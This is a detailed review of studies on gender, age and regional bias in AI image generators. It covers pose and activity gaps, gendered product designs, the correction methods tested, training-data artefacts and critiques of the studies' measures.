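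The researchers fixed the list of more than 500 features before comparing men with women, so they couldn't favor features that happened to differ by luck. With that many features, about 25 would still pass the usual 5% significance test by luck alone, so the researchers also used a stricter test that allows for the number of comparisons. The number of gaps in pose, activity and objects that passed the stricter test, counting each job separately, ranged from 51 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 823 for PixArt-Σ.

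The instructions make Gemini's wording gender-neutral, but the person is still visible in the image, so Gemini might describe the same stance as "posing" for a woman and "standing at a desk" for a man. To check for this, Chakraborty and colleagues used an object detector and a program that locates wrists to work out who was holding something, and the results agreed with Gemini on 81% of images. They also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answer the same questions about 800 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

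All the main gaps had the same direction in Gemini's and Claude's answers, but their sizes differed. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to be performing a task by Gemini's answers and 19 points less likely by Claude's. The direction of POSE's results is therefore more trustworthy than their size. The study used no human labels, though a few hundred would have helped to show which model was more accurate.

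### The role-specific gap

Some differences between the man and the woman in a pair have nothing to do with the job. If a model draws women smiling in every picture, a smiling woman electrician tells us little about how the model treats electricians. POSE deals with this by subtraction:

role-specific gap = (women − men, with the job) − (women − men, without a job)

Suppose 70% of women doctors and 40% of men doctors look at the camera, a gap of 30 points. In plain portraits, the figures are 90% and 85%, a gap of 5 points. The role-specific gap, the part that appears when the prompt mentions the job, is 30 − 5 = 25 points.

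The subtraction can also give a large number when the job pictures show no difference between men and women. In plain portraits, bare shoulders were about 60 points more common among women. Once the prompt named a job, everyone wore work clothes and the gap vanished, so the role-specific gap is 0 − 60 = −60 points. A reader needs to see both gaps as well as the difference between them.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that the gaps in activity and head pose appear only when the prompt names a job. The activity result is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody is doing a job in a plain portrait. The gap in working and posing must therefore be zero there, and they note in a supplementary caption that it is zero "by construction". Head pose is a better test because it can vary in plain portraits, and they found no gap there.

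The comparison also can't separate jobs from other activities. POSE didn't include prompts about, for example, a woman gardening or repairing a bicycle at home. Such prompts might produce the same gap, which would mean the cause is having something to do rather than having an occupation.

### Men working, women posing

In all four models, the men held more of the tools and were more often performing a task or looking down at their work. The women were more often idle, posing or framed as if for a portrait. PixArt-Σ showed the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 jobs, including some that women dominate.

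The example pictures in the paper exaggerate the pattern. For each job, the paper shows the pair with the largest gap among those whose corrected version kept the requested gender. A typical pair differs less, as the gap of 6 to 19 points in performing a task suggests.

The result for head pose contradicts the 2023 finding for DALL·E 2, where more women than men had their heads down. Differences between the models or the prompts could explain this. The disagreement also shows a problem with deciding in advance what a feature means. A lowered head can look submissive in a portrait, but someone soldering a circuit board is only looking at their work. An auditor who measures head angle without recording the activity can't tell these two cases apart.

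Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that posture and objects carry the bias as much as faces do. Their own scores suggest that expression and attire carry more of it:

| Model | Pose, activity, framing and objects | Expression and attire |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 1.15 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 1.47 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 1.42 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 1.59 |

These are the average gaps between the man and the woman, in standard deviations. The gap in expression and attire is about twice the gap in pose and objects, or slightly more. On FLUX.1-dev, for example, the share of pairs in which only the woman smiled was 34 percentage points higher than the share in which only the man did. Smiles and clothes were therefore worth auditing early, even if the early audits missed a good deal elsewhere. However, some of the attire gap may be harmless, and showing a woman posing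 while a man works is arguably a worse stereotype than showing her smiling more.

### Younger women, especially in well-paid jobs

The most consistent gap in POSE is in age, which the prompts never mentioned. Across 20 jobs and four models, the women looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations. The average difference was between 1.8 and 9.1 years, depending on the model. PixArt-Σ had the largest average, with gaps of about 24 years for janitors and 18 for teachers.

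An image classifier estimated these ages, and it could have created the gap by estimating all women to be a few years younger than they look to people. But a constant error wouldn't explain why the gap was wider in better-paid jobs in three of the models (rank correlations of −0.51 to −0.65 between pay and the woman's age relative to the man's). The exception was PixArt-Σ, where the gap was large but unrelated to pay.

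The women also looked younger in plain portraits, so naming a job isn't what creates the age gap.

### Do the models agree on the worst jobs?

The gap in pose and objects tended to be larger in jobs where women are rare. The rank correlation between the size of the gap and women's share of each job's US workforce was between −0.40 and −0.65, and was statistically significant for three of the four models. A user who asks for a woman electrician to break a stereotype is therefore more likely than a user who asks for a woman nurse to get a woman posing.

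Beyond this, the models have little in common. Chakraborty and colleagues ranked the 20 jobs by the size of the gap for each model, and the correlation between any two models' rankings was only 0.04 to 0.45. This is roughly what one would expect if only the share of women linked them. Two models that each have a correlation of −0.55 with the share of women, but are otherwise unrelated, would have a correlation of about 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30 with each other.

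Part of the disagreement is probably noise, because each job's score comes from 50 pairs. Depending on the model, between 12 and 19 of the 20 jobs had a gap clearly above zero. Even so, auditors have to test each model separately, because engineers may be the worst case on one model but not on another.

### Attempts to correct the gap

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested six methods for removing the role-specific gap in pose, activity and objects, and measured on new seeds how much of it each one removed. They checked how often the picture still showed the gender in the prompt, because a method that closes the gap by turning the woman into a man is not useful. The table covers the five methods run on all four models. The sixth, BiasMap, needs a component that only Stable Diffusion 2.0 has, and it removed 9% of the gap on that model.

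| Method | Role-specific gap removed | Images that show the requested gender |
|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction to the prompt | 14 to 18% | 97 to 100% |
| Use "person" in the early steps | 31 to 39% | 89 to 91% |
| Use one fixed gender in the early steps | 37 to 45% | 76 to 82% |
| Fair Diffusion | −29 to 29% | 95 to 99% |
| Average both genders in the early steps | 58 to 72% | 95 to 100% |

Rewriting the prompt barely helped. Three of the other methods act on the early denoising steps, because the model sets most of the layout then. If the images of the man and the woman share those steps, their poses and surroundings end up similar.

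It is hard to choose the wording for the shared steps. If the prompt starts with "man" and switches to "woman" later, the model often still draws a man. Starting with "person" causes a milder version of the same problem, because the model's default person is often not the gender the user wants.

Averaging avoids this. At each early step, the model makes one prediction for the man and one for the woman, and the sampler follows the midpoint:

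early steps: ½ × prediction(man) + ½ × prediction(woman)

later steps: prediction(requested gender)

The early phase lasts 20 of the 50 steps on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 6 of the 28 on FLUX.1-dev. The method needs no retraining and takes about 20% more computation.

In a further test on FLUX.1-dev, averaging the text embeddings of the two prompts aligned the poses as well as averaging the predictions did, but only 84% of the images showed the requested gender, compared with 98.6% with averaged predictions.

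### When a reversal looks like a success

Fair Diffusion did worst in the table, but it looked best on one of the paper's two measures. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) designed it to change who appears in an image. During denoising, it steers the image towards one written concept and away from another, choosing the direction at random so that about half of the firefighters are women and half are men.

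For each job, Chakraborty and colleagues used the two features most typical of the men's images and the two most typical of the women's to steer images of each gender away from its stereotype. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, this often overcorrected. In one pair of janitor images, the woman mops while the man stands idle.

Their first measure didn't detect this because it is a signed score. To calculate it for janitors, they take the images of the other 19 jobs and work out how the women differ from the men. They then score how far each picture of a janitor leans in that direction. The gap between the woman's score and the man's is positive if the woman looks more stereotypically female, and negative if the man does. When the researchers average these gaps, the positive and negative ones cancel.

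A simplified example with two features shows the effect. The numbers are invented, and a positive number means a gap in the stereotypical direction.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Man more often holds the tool | 20 points | −25 points |
| Woman more often faces the camera | 20 points | 25 points |
| Total with signs | 40 points | 0 points |
| Total without signs | 40 points | 50 points |

The woman now holds the tool more often than the man, and she faces the camera even more than before. The man and the woman differ more than they did at the start, even though the signed total is zero, the score for a perfect result.

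Similarly, on Stable Diffusion 2.0, Fair Diffusion cut the signed score from 0.42 to 0.02, the lowest of any correction on that model. But the second measure, which adds up the role-specific gaps without their signs, rose to 129% of its original size, and the number of statistically significant gaps rose from 51 to 189. Fair Diffusion also raised the unsigned total on FLUX.1-dev, to 105% of the original, but reduced it by 12% and 29% on the other two models.

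Friedrich and colleagues didn't design Fair Diffusion for poses, so this isn't quite a fair test of it. Chakraborty and colleagues also used only one steering strength for each model, and a weaker one might have overshot less.

The paper's abstract reports that averaging reduces the gap by 79 to 97% on a signed measure. This is an odd choice, because the paper recommends measures that ignore the sign. On the unsigned measure, the reduction is 58 to 72%.

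The true figure probably lies between the two. The signed score understates the gap because opposite gaps cancel, while the unsigned measure overstates it because, as with Zhang and colleagues' clothing score, chance alone keeps it above zero. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, averaging left 38% of the unsigned gap, which is within the range expected by chance. On the other three models, the remainder was 11 to 20 points higher than chance would typically produce, so some real gap was left.

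### What averaging doesn't fix

Averaging narrows the gap by raising the share of images in which women perform a task by 3 to 10 percentage points and lowering the share for men by 2 to 6 points. In one pair of pilots, the man was working and the woman was posing before the correction. Afterward both pose, which doesn't help someone who wants a picture of a woman pilot flying the plane.

The method helped much less with expression and attire, where the gap was larger to begin with. That gap fell by only 13 to 28%, probably because the model determines these details in the later steps, which the man and the woman don't share. The age gap fell by 29 to 40%. The number of pairs in which only the woman wore jewellery rose slightly.

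As a side effect, the correction changed the apparent skin tone in about half of the pairs. It also raised the share of women whose gender Claude couldn't classify from 13% to 21%, so some of the improvement may come from women looking less distinctly female.

POSE also covers a narrow range of images. It used two genders, English prompts, one sentence template, 20 jobs from US statistics and one person per picture. All four models are open, so anyone can download and modify them. The evidence on commercial systems comes from the narrower studies of smiles, faces and roles, and Weinmann and colleagues' results for Midjourney and DALL·E 3 differ too much to assume that POSE's figures apply to either.

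Averaging also requires control over the individual denoising steps. The company that runs a commercial generator could add averaging, but its customers usually can't. They can only reword the prompt, which removed less than a fifth of the gap in POSE's tests.

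## Images without people, and people placed in different settings

If a picture shows a woman with a handbag, the word "woman" in the prompt may have produced the bag directly, or the model may have added it to suit the figure it was drawing. Leaving people out removes the second possibility, and researchers have done this with prompts for products. They have also done the reverse, naming an object or a place in the prompt and recording who appears.

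### Laptops for women and sofas for men

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, audited AI-generated images of eight products: cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. Their method, called SODA, starts from a base prompt such as "car, one product only, no people". Nine more prompts add a buyer group, as in "car for women, one product only, no people", covering men, women, three age groups and four ethnic groups. In the 2026 revision, the researchers ran each prompt 20 times on each of five models, which gave 8,000 images.

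GPT-4o, a vision-language model, recorded eight attributes of each image. Four were used for every product: the colour of the product, the colour of the background, and whether each carried text. GPT-4o chose the other four, such as the shape of a car's headlights, based on sample images of each product. One of the researchers, who had not worked on this step, checked 1,040 of the recorded values and agreed with 92.3% of them.

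These are some of the changes that followed when the prompt named a gender:

| Prompt | Model | Most common with the base prompt | Most common with the buyer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup for women | Qwen-Image | plain rim (100%) | gold-trimmed rim (100%) |
| Teddy bear for women | FLUX.2 Pro | no accessory (85%) | bow (100%) |
| Toaster for women | GPT Image-1 | silver (100%) | light pink (90%) |
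| Car for women | Qwen-Image | coupe (90%) | hatchback (90%) |
| Laptop for women | Imagen 4 | silver (80%) | rose gold (80%) |
| Toaster for men | FLUX.2 Pro | silver (100%) | black (85%) |

All 20 of the laptops FLUX.2 Pro drew for women were rose gold, and all 20 of its sofas for men were charcoal grey. Age and ethnicity changed the products too. GPT Image-1 drew hatchbacks for young adults and SUVs for Black people, and it printed "Latinx Time" on some clocks.

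Choi and colleagues count 852 cases in which all 20 images share an attribute value, which they describe as 26.6% of all combinations of model, product and group. That can't be right, because there are only 360 such combinations. The percentage does fit if attributes are counted too, since five models, eight products, ten prompts and eight attributes make 3,200 combinations. The total is then much less alarming, because it probably includes many features unrelated to stereotypes, such as 20 backgrounds without text. Uniformity was also common with base prompts, which name no one. For example, GPT Image-1's base prompt for a car produced 20 sedans out of 20.

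### Measuring the shift

To measure how far a prompt moves the images, Choi and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For one attribute, let *P* be the share of each value with the base prompt, *Q* the share with the buyer named, and *M* the average of the two. Then

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The result is 0 if the two sets have the same mix of values and 1 if they have no value in common. If all 20 base laptops are silver and all 20 laptops for women are rose gold, the divergence for colour is 1. If half of the laptops for women are silver and half are rose gold, it is 0.31. The score for a prompt is the average over the eight attributes.

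The same formula can compare men's products with women's. The divergence is 0.73 for product colour and 0.48 for background colour, so gender changed the background as well as the product. Cars score 1, the maximum, for "body type", but this seems to come from GPT Image-1 alone, since the other models' lists use "body style" or "body shape" instead. The score for "body style" is still large, at 0.60.

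### Is the default product made for men?

Choi and colleagues conclude that images from the base prompts look most like those for middle-aged people, white people and men. The scores support this better for age and ethnicity than for gender. Images for middle-aged people diverge least from the base images, with an average score of 0.222, followed by those for white people at 0.234. The gender gap is small, with men at 0.266 and women at 0.295, and on FLUX.2 Pro women score lower than men.

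Averaging the published scores by product shows a clearer pattern:

| Product | Divergence for men | Divergence for women | Models in which women's images diverge more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.229 | 0.337 | 5 of 5 |
| Backpack | 0.235 | 0.295 | 5 of 5 |
| Sofa | 0.264 | 0.326 | 4 of 5 |
| Toaster | 0.241 | 0.276 | 3 of 5 |
| Laptop | 0.204 | 0.225 | 3 of 5 |
| Cup | 0.324 | 0.352 | 2 of 5 |
| Clock | 0.327 | 0.295 | 3 of 5 |
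| Teddy bear | 0.303 | 0.253 | 0 of 5 |

In every model, the default car is closer to the car for men, and the default teddy bear is closer to the teddy bear for women. The default seems to follow each product's gender associations, so these data don't show a general male default for objects.

A low score is also ambiguous. It may mean that the default already suits the group, or that the phrase has little effect on the model. "For middle-aged people" is an unusual thing to write about a toaster, and a model that mostly ignored it would produce a low score whatever its default looked like. On Stable Diffusion XL, which has the lowest scores overall, only 18 of the 72 combinations of product and group differed from the base images by clearly more than chance. (With 20 images per prompt, chance alone keeps every score above zero.)

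### Doesn't "for women" ask for a difference?

Someone who types "laptop for women" has asked for something other than a plain laptop, so a model that ignored "for women" would be following the prompt badly. Choi and colleagues accept that differences between groups are not a problem in themselves, but they object to exaggerating those differences beyond people's real preferences.

That reply works for the uniform sets, because women clearly don't all choose rose gold laptops. It works less well for the other sets, because the researchers would need data on what women buy to show that 90% hatchbacks is an exaggeration, and they don't have any.

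The comparison with the base prompt is also weak because naming any buyer may change the product. With "clock for men", FLUX.2 Pro switched from wall clocks to wristwatches in all 20 images. The reported gap between men and women for type of clock is zero, so the prompt for women must have produced wristwatches too, and the switch is not evidence of a gender stereotype. A control prompt such as "clock for adults" would have revealed this effect. The direct comparison between men and women is more reliable because both prompts name a buyer.

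When asked for a "cup for women", Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro drew menstrual cups. Choi and colleagues call this the most extreme bias in the study, but it may partly reflect an ambiguous prompt, since "cup for women" can mean a menstrual cup. These images also inflate the results, because Imagen 4's highest score for either gender is the one for women's cups.

The researchers also tested other wordings. "Targeted at" left the gap between groups almost unchanged (−0.4%), and "designed for" reduced it by 10.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on the word "for". But the objection still applies, because these prompts also request a product that suits the group. A better test would mention gender only in passing, as in "a laptop on a woman's desk". Mannering's prompts, such as "Things owned by a man", came closer to this and still produced more ties for men and more handbags for women.

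### Asking for no stereotypes

Choi and colleagues found that adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the gap between groups by 31% on average. They tested three models on cars and sofas, which they had picked because the gaps there were large. Little of the drop can come from the tendency of extreme values to shrink when measured again, because the wording "targeted at" barely changed the gap in the same cases.

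The images within each group didn't always become more varied, though. The researchers' measure of uniformity fell by 5.5% on FLUX.2 Pro but rose by 9.9% on GPT Image-1 and 19.3% on Qwen-Image. On GPT Image-1, the cars for men and women converged on nearly the same design. Choi and colleagues describe this as replacing one stereotype with another, which seems too harsh, since a car that looks the same for both groups is not a gender stereotype. The convergence shows a lack of variety, which GPT Image-1 already had with the base prompt.

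### Hidden changes to the prompt

Some of these differences may arise before the image model receives the prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied commercial systems in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt, usually without showing the user the new version. They submitted 280 everyday prompts such as "a living room", first without naming a country and then naming one. The rewriting added little to prompts that named the United States, but it added a narrow, stereotyped vocabulary to prompts that named many other countries. When the researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open models that have no rewriting step, the rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures.

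Urman and colleagues' study is about countries, but a rewriting step could turn "laptop for women" into "a rose gold laptop" in the same way. Imagen 4 appears in both studies, and GPT Image-1 is the predecessor of another system that Urman and colleagues tested. Stable Diffusion XL has no built-in rewriting step and shows the weakest effects in SODA, which fits this explanation. It also followed instructions worst, with 56% of its images breaking the rule against people or the rule of one product per picture. Choi and colleagues' results describe what users of the commercial systems get, but they can't show which part of the system causes the effects.

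### From the object to the person

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* uses prompts that leave gender open, such as "a person and a pillow" or "a person in the classroom". The prompts cover 500 objects, 737 places, 1,405 activities and 575 jobs, and each of five models generated 200 images per prompt.

A vision-language model then labelled each person's gender from a cropped image, so that most of the room could not influence the label. It mislabelled one image in a separate set of 229 labelled images. The table gives the share of women in some of the most lopsided groups of prompts, averaged over the models.

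| Named in the prompt | Mostly women | Mostly men |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | football 2%, car maintenance 8%, computer games 9% |
| Place | schools 68%, childcare 60%, shops 55% | car-related places 7%, baseball grounds 7%, industrial sites 9% |
| Object | underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | metal objects 21%, vehicles 26%, musical instruments 27% |
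| Job | nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | installation 0%, construction 1%, woodworking 1% |

Job prompts give the most extreme results, and most of them produce almost only men. Object prompts are less skewed, with a typical one producing about 40% women. Audits that test only jobs therefore cover only the area where the imbalance is greatest.

These percentages combine a general tendency to show men with the associations of each object. Most places appear mainly with men, so shops are among the most female places at only 55%. Musical instruments show both effects. Flutes and violins appear with women more often than guitars and drums do, in line with human stereotypes, but men still hold most of the instruments.

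The percentages also answer a different question from SODA's. They give the probability of a woman when the prompt names an object, whereas SODA and the same-seed experiments ask which objects appear when the prompt names a woman. If a model's associations were consistent in both directions, Bayes' rule would connect the two:

P(object | woman) / P(object | man) = [P(woman | object) / P(man | object)] × [P(man) / P(woman)]

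Suppose that women appear in 30% of all images and in 45% of those with flowers. The ratio is then (0.45 / 0.55) × (0.70 / 0.30) = 1.9, so flowers are nearly twice as common with women, even though most of the people with flowers are men. An auditor who looked only at the 45% would wrongly conclude that flowers are associated with men.

An image generator might draw a man whenever the prompt mentions a guitar and still never add a guitar to a picture of a man, so it matters that the two designs partly agree. Fruit appears mostly with women here (63%), and Wu and colleagues found more salads and meals in images from feminine prompts. Baseball is strongly associated with men in both studies.

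The five models also closely match in which prompts produce women. In Chakraborty and colleagues' results for pose and objects, by contrast, different models had their largest gaps in different jobs. Some of that variation was noise, but models seem to be more alike in which gender they show doing something than in how they depict it.

The researchers probably missed some stereotyping because they discarded every image that showed both a man and a woman, along with those that showed nobody or nobody whose gender was clear. They kept 94% of the job images but only 62% of the activity images. They would have discarded a picture of a woman cooking while a man watches, and Wan and Chang found much stronger stereotypes in pictures of two people than in single portraits.

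The results also don't show whether the models exaggerate real gender differences outside jobs, because the researchers had no statistics for comparison there. Women appear in 68% of the images of laundry and 34% of those of ordinary work activities. The researchers suspect exaggeration here too, but testing this would require time-use surveys.

### The same worker in a supermarket

Kolli and colleagues prompted four models to generate images of workers in 92 jobs, with no setting, in a place that suits the job, and in one that doesn't. A doctor might appear in a clinic or in a supermarket. The prompts didn't state a gender, except through a few job titles such as "waitress" and "seamstress". With 18 prompts per job and 10 images per prompt on each model, they generated 66,240 images, which GPT-5-mini labelled for 30 attributes of the people, objects, scene and camera.

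The gender of the people shown hardly changed with the setting. Dancers were women in 98 to 100% of images, depending on the model, and nurses in 99%. Carpenters were men in 97 to 100% and mechanics in 94 to 100%. Kolli and colleagues selected these examples for their stability from more than 96,000 combinations of job and label, so the examples don't show how strong the pattern usually is.

The figures for some clothes and tools were also stable. Those for pharmacists' coats and welders' gloves differed by less than 5 percentage points between settings on every model, but the figure for surgeons' scrubs on FLUX.1 varied by 12 points.

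The absolute figures for clothing are harder to interpret. Kolli and colleagues report coats in 31 to 50% of the images of doctors, but the percentages for coats, shirts and aprons are each close to a third on three models, and those for coats and shirts are each close to a half on Qwen-Image. This would make sense if the percentages were shares of all the garments listed rather than of all the images, in which case nearly every doctor could be wearing a coat. The stability of the percentages between settings is more reliable than their absolute values.

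### Why concentration rises and falls at once

The main measure in this study is concentration:

concentration = 1 − *H* / log *K*

*H* is the entropy of an attribute's values, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and *K* is the number of possible values. Concentration is 1 if every image has the same value and 0 if all values are equally common.

Moving workers to unrelated settings raised concentration from 0.452 to 0.499 when Kolli and colleagues pooled the images of all jobs. When they calculated it for each job and then took the average, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694. An invented example shows how both can happen. Take a lighting attribute with four possible values (warm, cool, neutral and mixed) and two jobs:

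| | No setting | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Bakers | 100% warm | 90% neutral, 10% warm |
| Chemists | 100% cool | 90% neutral, 10% cool |
| Average concentration per job | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Concentration of all images together | 0.50 | 0.72 |

In the supermarket, each job's images are less uniform than before, but bakers and chemists look more like each other. In the real data too, unrelated settings made different jobs look more alike, but they did not make each job's images more uniform. A reader might misunderstand this from the abstract, which says that concentration increases.

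The changes differ by type of attribute:

| Attributes | Change in pooled concentration | Change in average per job |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.042 | −0.035 |
| Objects | +0.058 | −0.041 |
| Scene | +0.093 | +0.015 |
| Camera | −0.003 | −0.062 |

The scene changed most in the pooled data. The camera figure is near zero because framing became more uniform (+0.120) while depth of field became more varied (−0.154). The framing result is uncertain because when the researchers requested a particular framing, GPT-5-mini reported it in only 58 to 68% of images, compared with 99 to 100% for gender. Some of those mismatches may come from the image generators, which don't always follow the prompt.

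Kolli and colleagues warn that concentration does not necessarily mean harm. Camera perspective has one of the highest concentration scores in the study, at 0.972, but it is hard to see who is harmed when most pictures have the same viewpoint. A low score doesn't guarantee fairness either. Facial hair scores 0.030 because the pooled images divide almost evenly between people who have it and people who don't. If every man had a beard and no woman did, and there were equal numbers of men and women, the score would be zero. The score can show a difference between men and women only if the auditor calculates it separately for each gender.

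The strongest patterns in these images concern people, above all their gender, which is a good reason to keep counting faces. These patterns also limit what this design can show about the rest of the picture, since three of the four models drew no male dancers.

### Dirt roads and paved roads

Research on regional bias has gone further in separating objects from their backgrounds. Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models*, used prompts such as "car in Africa" on an early Stable Diffusion model. They used software to separate the object from the background in each image, then compared both parts with real photographs. Their coverage score is the share of real photographs that have a similar generated image. The background score was twice as high in the best region, Southeast Asia, as in the worst, Africa. The object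 score was only 1.2 times as high in the best region as in the worst.

Changing the prompt "car in Europe" to "European car", and making the same change for the other regions, raised background coverage by 20% on average and by 52% in the worst region. Sureddy and colleagues suspected that "in Europe" works as an instruction to depict Europe. Similarly, "for women" may work as an instruction to depict femininity.

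*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 160,000 images of ten everyday objects in 16 countries, generated by four open models. In these images, 77% of cars in Nigeria were on dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of cars in the United States were on paved roads. On a diversity scale from 0 to 1, backgrounds scored 0.31 and objects 0.44. Real photographs also scored lower for backgrounds (0.42) than for objects (0.60). The generated images had about three quarters of the real diversity in both cases, so although Basu and colleagues emphasise the low background score, the models don't seem to do worse with backgrounds than with objects.

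In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), all five models defaulted to a modern look when the prompt named no country, as they did for the United States. The images that evaluators judged for *Back to the Communities* (2025) showed only rural and poorer scenes, even when the prompt named Kampala, Uganda's capital. The object studies by Sureddy and Basu and their colleagues vary the region but not the gender, so they can't show whether models would put a Nigerian woman's car on a different road from a Nigerian man's.

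## How gendered detail enters the image: training data and generation steps

Image generators learn from pictures with captions. A caption is attached to the whole picture and doesn't mark which part a word like "woman" describes. If photos of women and photos of men tend to have different settings, a model can learn to associate those settings with the words "woman" and "man" too.

There is good evidence that photos differ in this way, and that the gender word in a prompt affects the whole layout of a generated image. The evidence that generators copy these particular patterns from their training images is less direct.

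### Guessing gender with the person hidden

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, measured how much of a photo varies with gender. They used COCO and OpenImages, two photo collections common in computer vision research. They removed part of every photo and, for each kind of removal, trained a separate classifier to tell photos labelled "female" from those labelled "male". The classifiers' scores show how much information about gender was left after each removal.

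The score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen female-labelled photo a higher "female" rating than a randomly chosen photo with the other label. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the classifier could see | Score on COCO |
|---|---|
| The whole photo | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background and the person's blank outline | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the photo | 75.4% |
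| The person's blank outline alone | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The rectangle alone | 58.0% |
| The photo's average colour | 58.0% |

The person is the classifier's best clue to gender, since removing the background barely lowered its score. But the classifier still did well with the person hidden, partly because the mask itself reveals information about them. A mask that follows the person's outline shows hair, clothes and pose. Even a rectangular mask shows how much of the photo the person fills, which in COCO averages 18% for women and 13% for men.

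The rest of the signal comes from the scene. The classifier associated athletic settings with men and city backgrounds with women. The objects that best predicted men were skateboards, ties and snowboards, and those that best predicted women were hair driers, handbags and teddy bears. A classifier given only 10 of COCO's 80 object types, chosen at random, still scored 58.0%, and one given 30 scored 66.8%, so the signal doesn't depend on a few stereotyped objects. Average colour helps predict gender because many of the men are on grass, while many of the women are in close-ups.

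Some of these scores may overstate the role of the background. The list of objects includes ties and handbags, which people wear or carry. COCO's gender labels also come from captions, and a caption writer who couldn't see a distant skateboarder clearly may have guessed "man" from the skateboard. OpenImages, whose labels don't come from captions, gave a lower score with the rectangle in place (63.1%), though still well above chance.

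Meister and colleagues also examined a method that trains a network to erase whatever reveals gender, and found that 76.8% of the erased pixels were in the background. They take this as a sign that the method mostly targets the scene, but the background is much larger than the person. If one person fills 13 to 18% of a photo, erasing pixels at random would take 82 to 87% of them from the background, so the method probably erased slightly more of the person than random erasure would have.

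The patterns in COCO resemble those in generated images. Ties and handbags were also among the clearest differences in Mannering's experiment. The classifier rated small figures in active poses, such as jumping, as most male, and larger figures standing still as most female. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar contrast between working men and posing women. The resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that the generators learned the contrast from photos like these.

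### From photo collections to the web

Generators learn from far larger collections than COCO. One of the best known, LAION-400M, contains 400 million pictures from the web with their accompanying text. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find about 200 million people in 107.5 million of these pictures and label their apparent gender. The software labelled around 42% as men and 35% as women, and couldn't assign the rest to one gender.

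Only 17% of the pictures showed both men and women. Girrbach and colleagues point out that this gives a model many chances to link gender with everything else in the picture, because the text describes the picture as a whole.

They also looked for topics that occur unusually often with each group. Sports were more common among the top topics for men. For white women, the list included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, but also surfing and BMX. This is weaker evidence about backgrounds than the COCO experiment. The topics come from descriptions that a vision-language model wrote for each person, so some associations may be that model's own. The gender classifier also sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden, which would exaggerate any link between clothing and gender.

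The most useful part of the study compares the training data with the generated images. For each of about 2,300 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the researchers calculated the share of women in LAION pictures whose accompanying text contained the word. They then generated images for each word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, aiming for 100 usable ones, and calculated the share of women again. The two shares had a correlation of 0.80, and a linear fit explained 63 to 64% of the variation between words.

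The abstract describes this as predicting 60–70% of gender bias. The percentage measures how closely a straight line fits the relationship between the share of women in the training pictures and in the generated ones, not how much of the bias the data caused or how faithfully the model reproduced the data. Suppose women make up 40%, 50% and 60% of the training pictures for three words, and 10%, 50% and 90% of the generated ones. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so the data would "predict" 100% of the bias, even though the model makes the bias four times as large.

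Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of a larger collection, LAION-5B, so LAION-400M is a stand-in for its real training data. The comparison also covers only who appears in the images, so it doesn't show whether a link between women and salads in the training pictures leads a generator to add salads to pictures of women. The new labels would let researchers check that for each object. Training the same generator on two versions of the data, with and without the link, would be a stronger test, but an expensive one.

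### Is the bias already in the text embedding?

Wu and colleagues compared the text embeddings of their neutral, masculine and feminine prompts using cosine similarity:

cos(*t*, *t*′) = (*t* · *t*′) / (‖*t*‖ × ‖*t*′‖)

Here *t* and *t*′ are the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. The formula multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by both arrows' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

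The researchers repeated the comparison at the end of denoising, on the compressed image. These are the average similarities for the GCC prompts:

| Model | Text: neutral and feminine | Text: neutral and masculine | After denoising: neutral and feminine | After denoising: neutral and masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| SD 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.767 | 0.790 |
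| SD 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.755 | 0.782 |

*Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* finds that the neutral prompt is closer to the masculine prompt than to the feminine one in every case. It concludes that gender bias "originates from text embedding" and continues through the generation process.

The similarity scores don't fully support that conclusion. When two prompts share a seed, a different word can affect the picture only through the text embedding, so the embeddings must differ. The question is whether the embedding of "woman" already includes something like a kitchen, or whether the network that draws the picture adds the kitchen later. Cosine similarity can't distinguish these cases because it reduces hundreds of numbers to one and doesn't show which of them differ.

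The sizes of the gaps don't fit the conclusion well either. Measured as distance (1 minus similarity), the feminine prompts in SD 1.4's text embeddings are about a third further from the neutral ones than the masculine prompts are (0.091 against 0.069). In SD 2.0, which uses a different text encoder, they are only about a tenth further (0.020 against 0.018). But after denoising, the difference is between 11% and 14% in all three models. If the gap in the text embeddings determined the gap in the images, SD 1.4 should still have a clearly larger gap after denoising.

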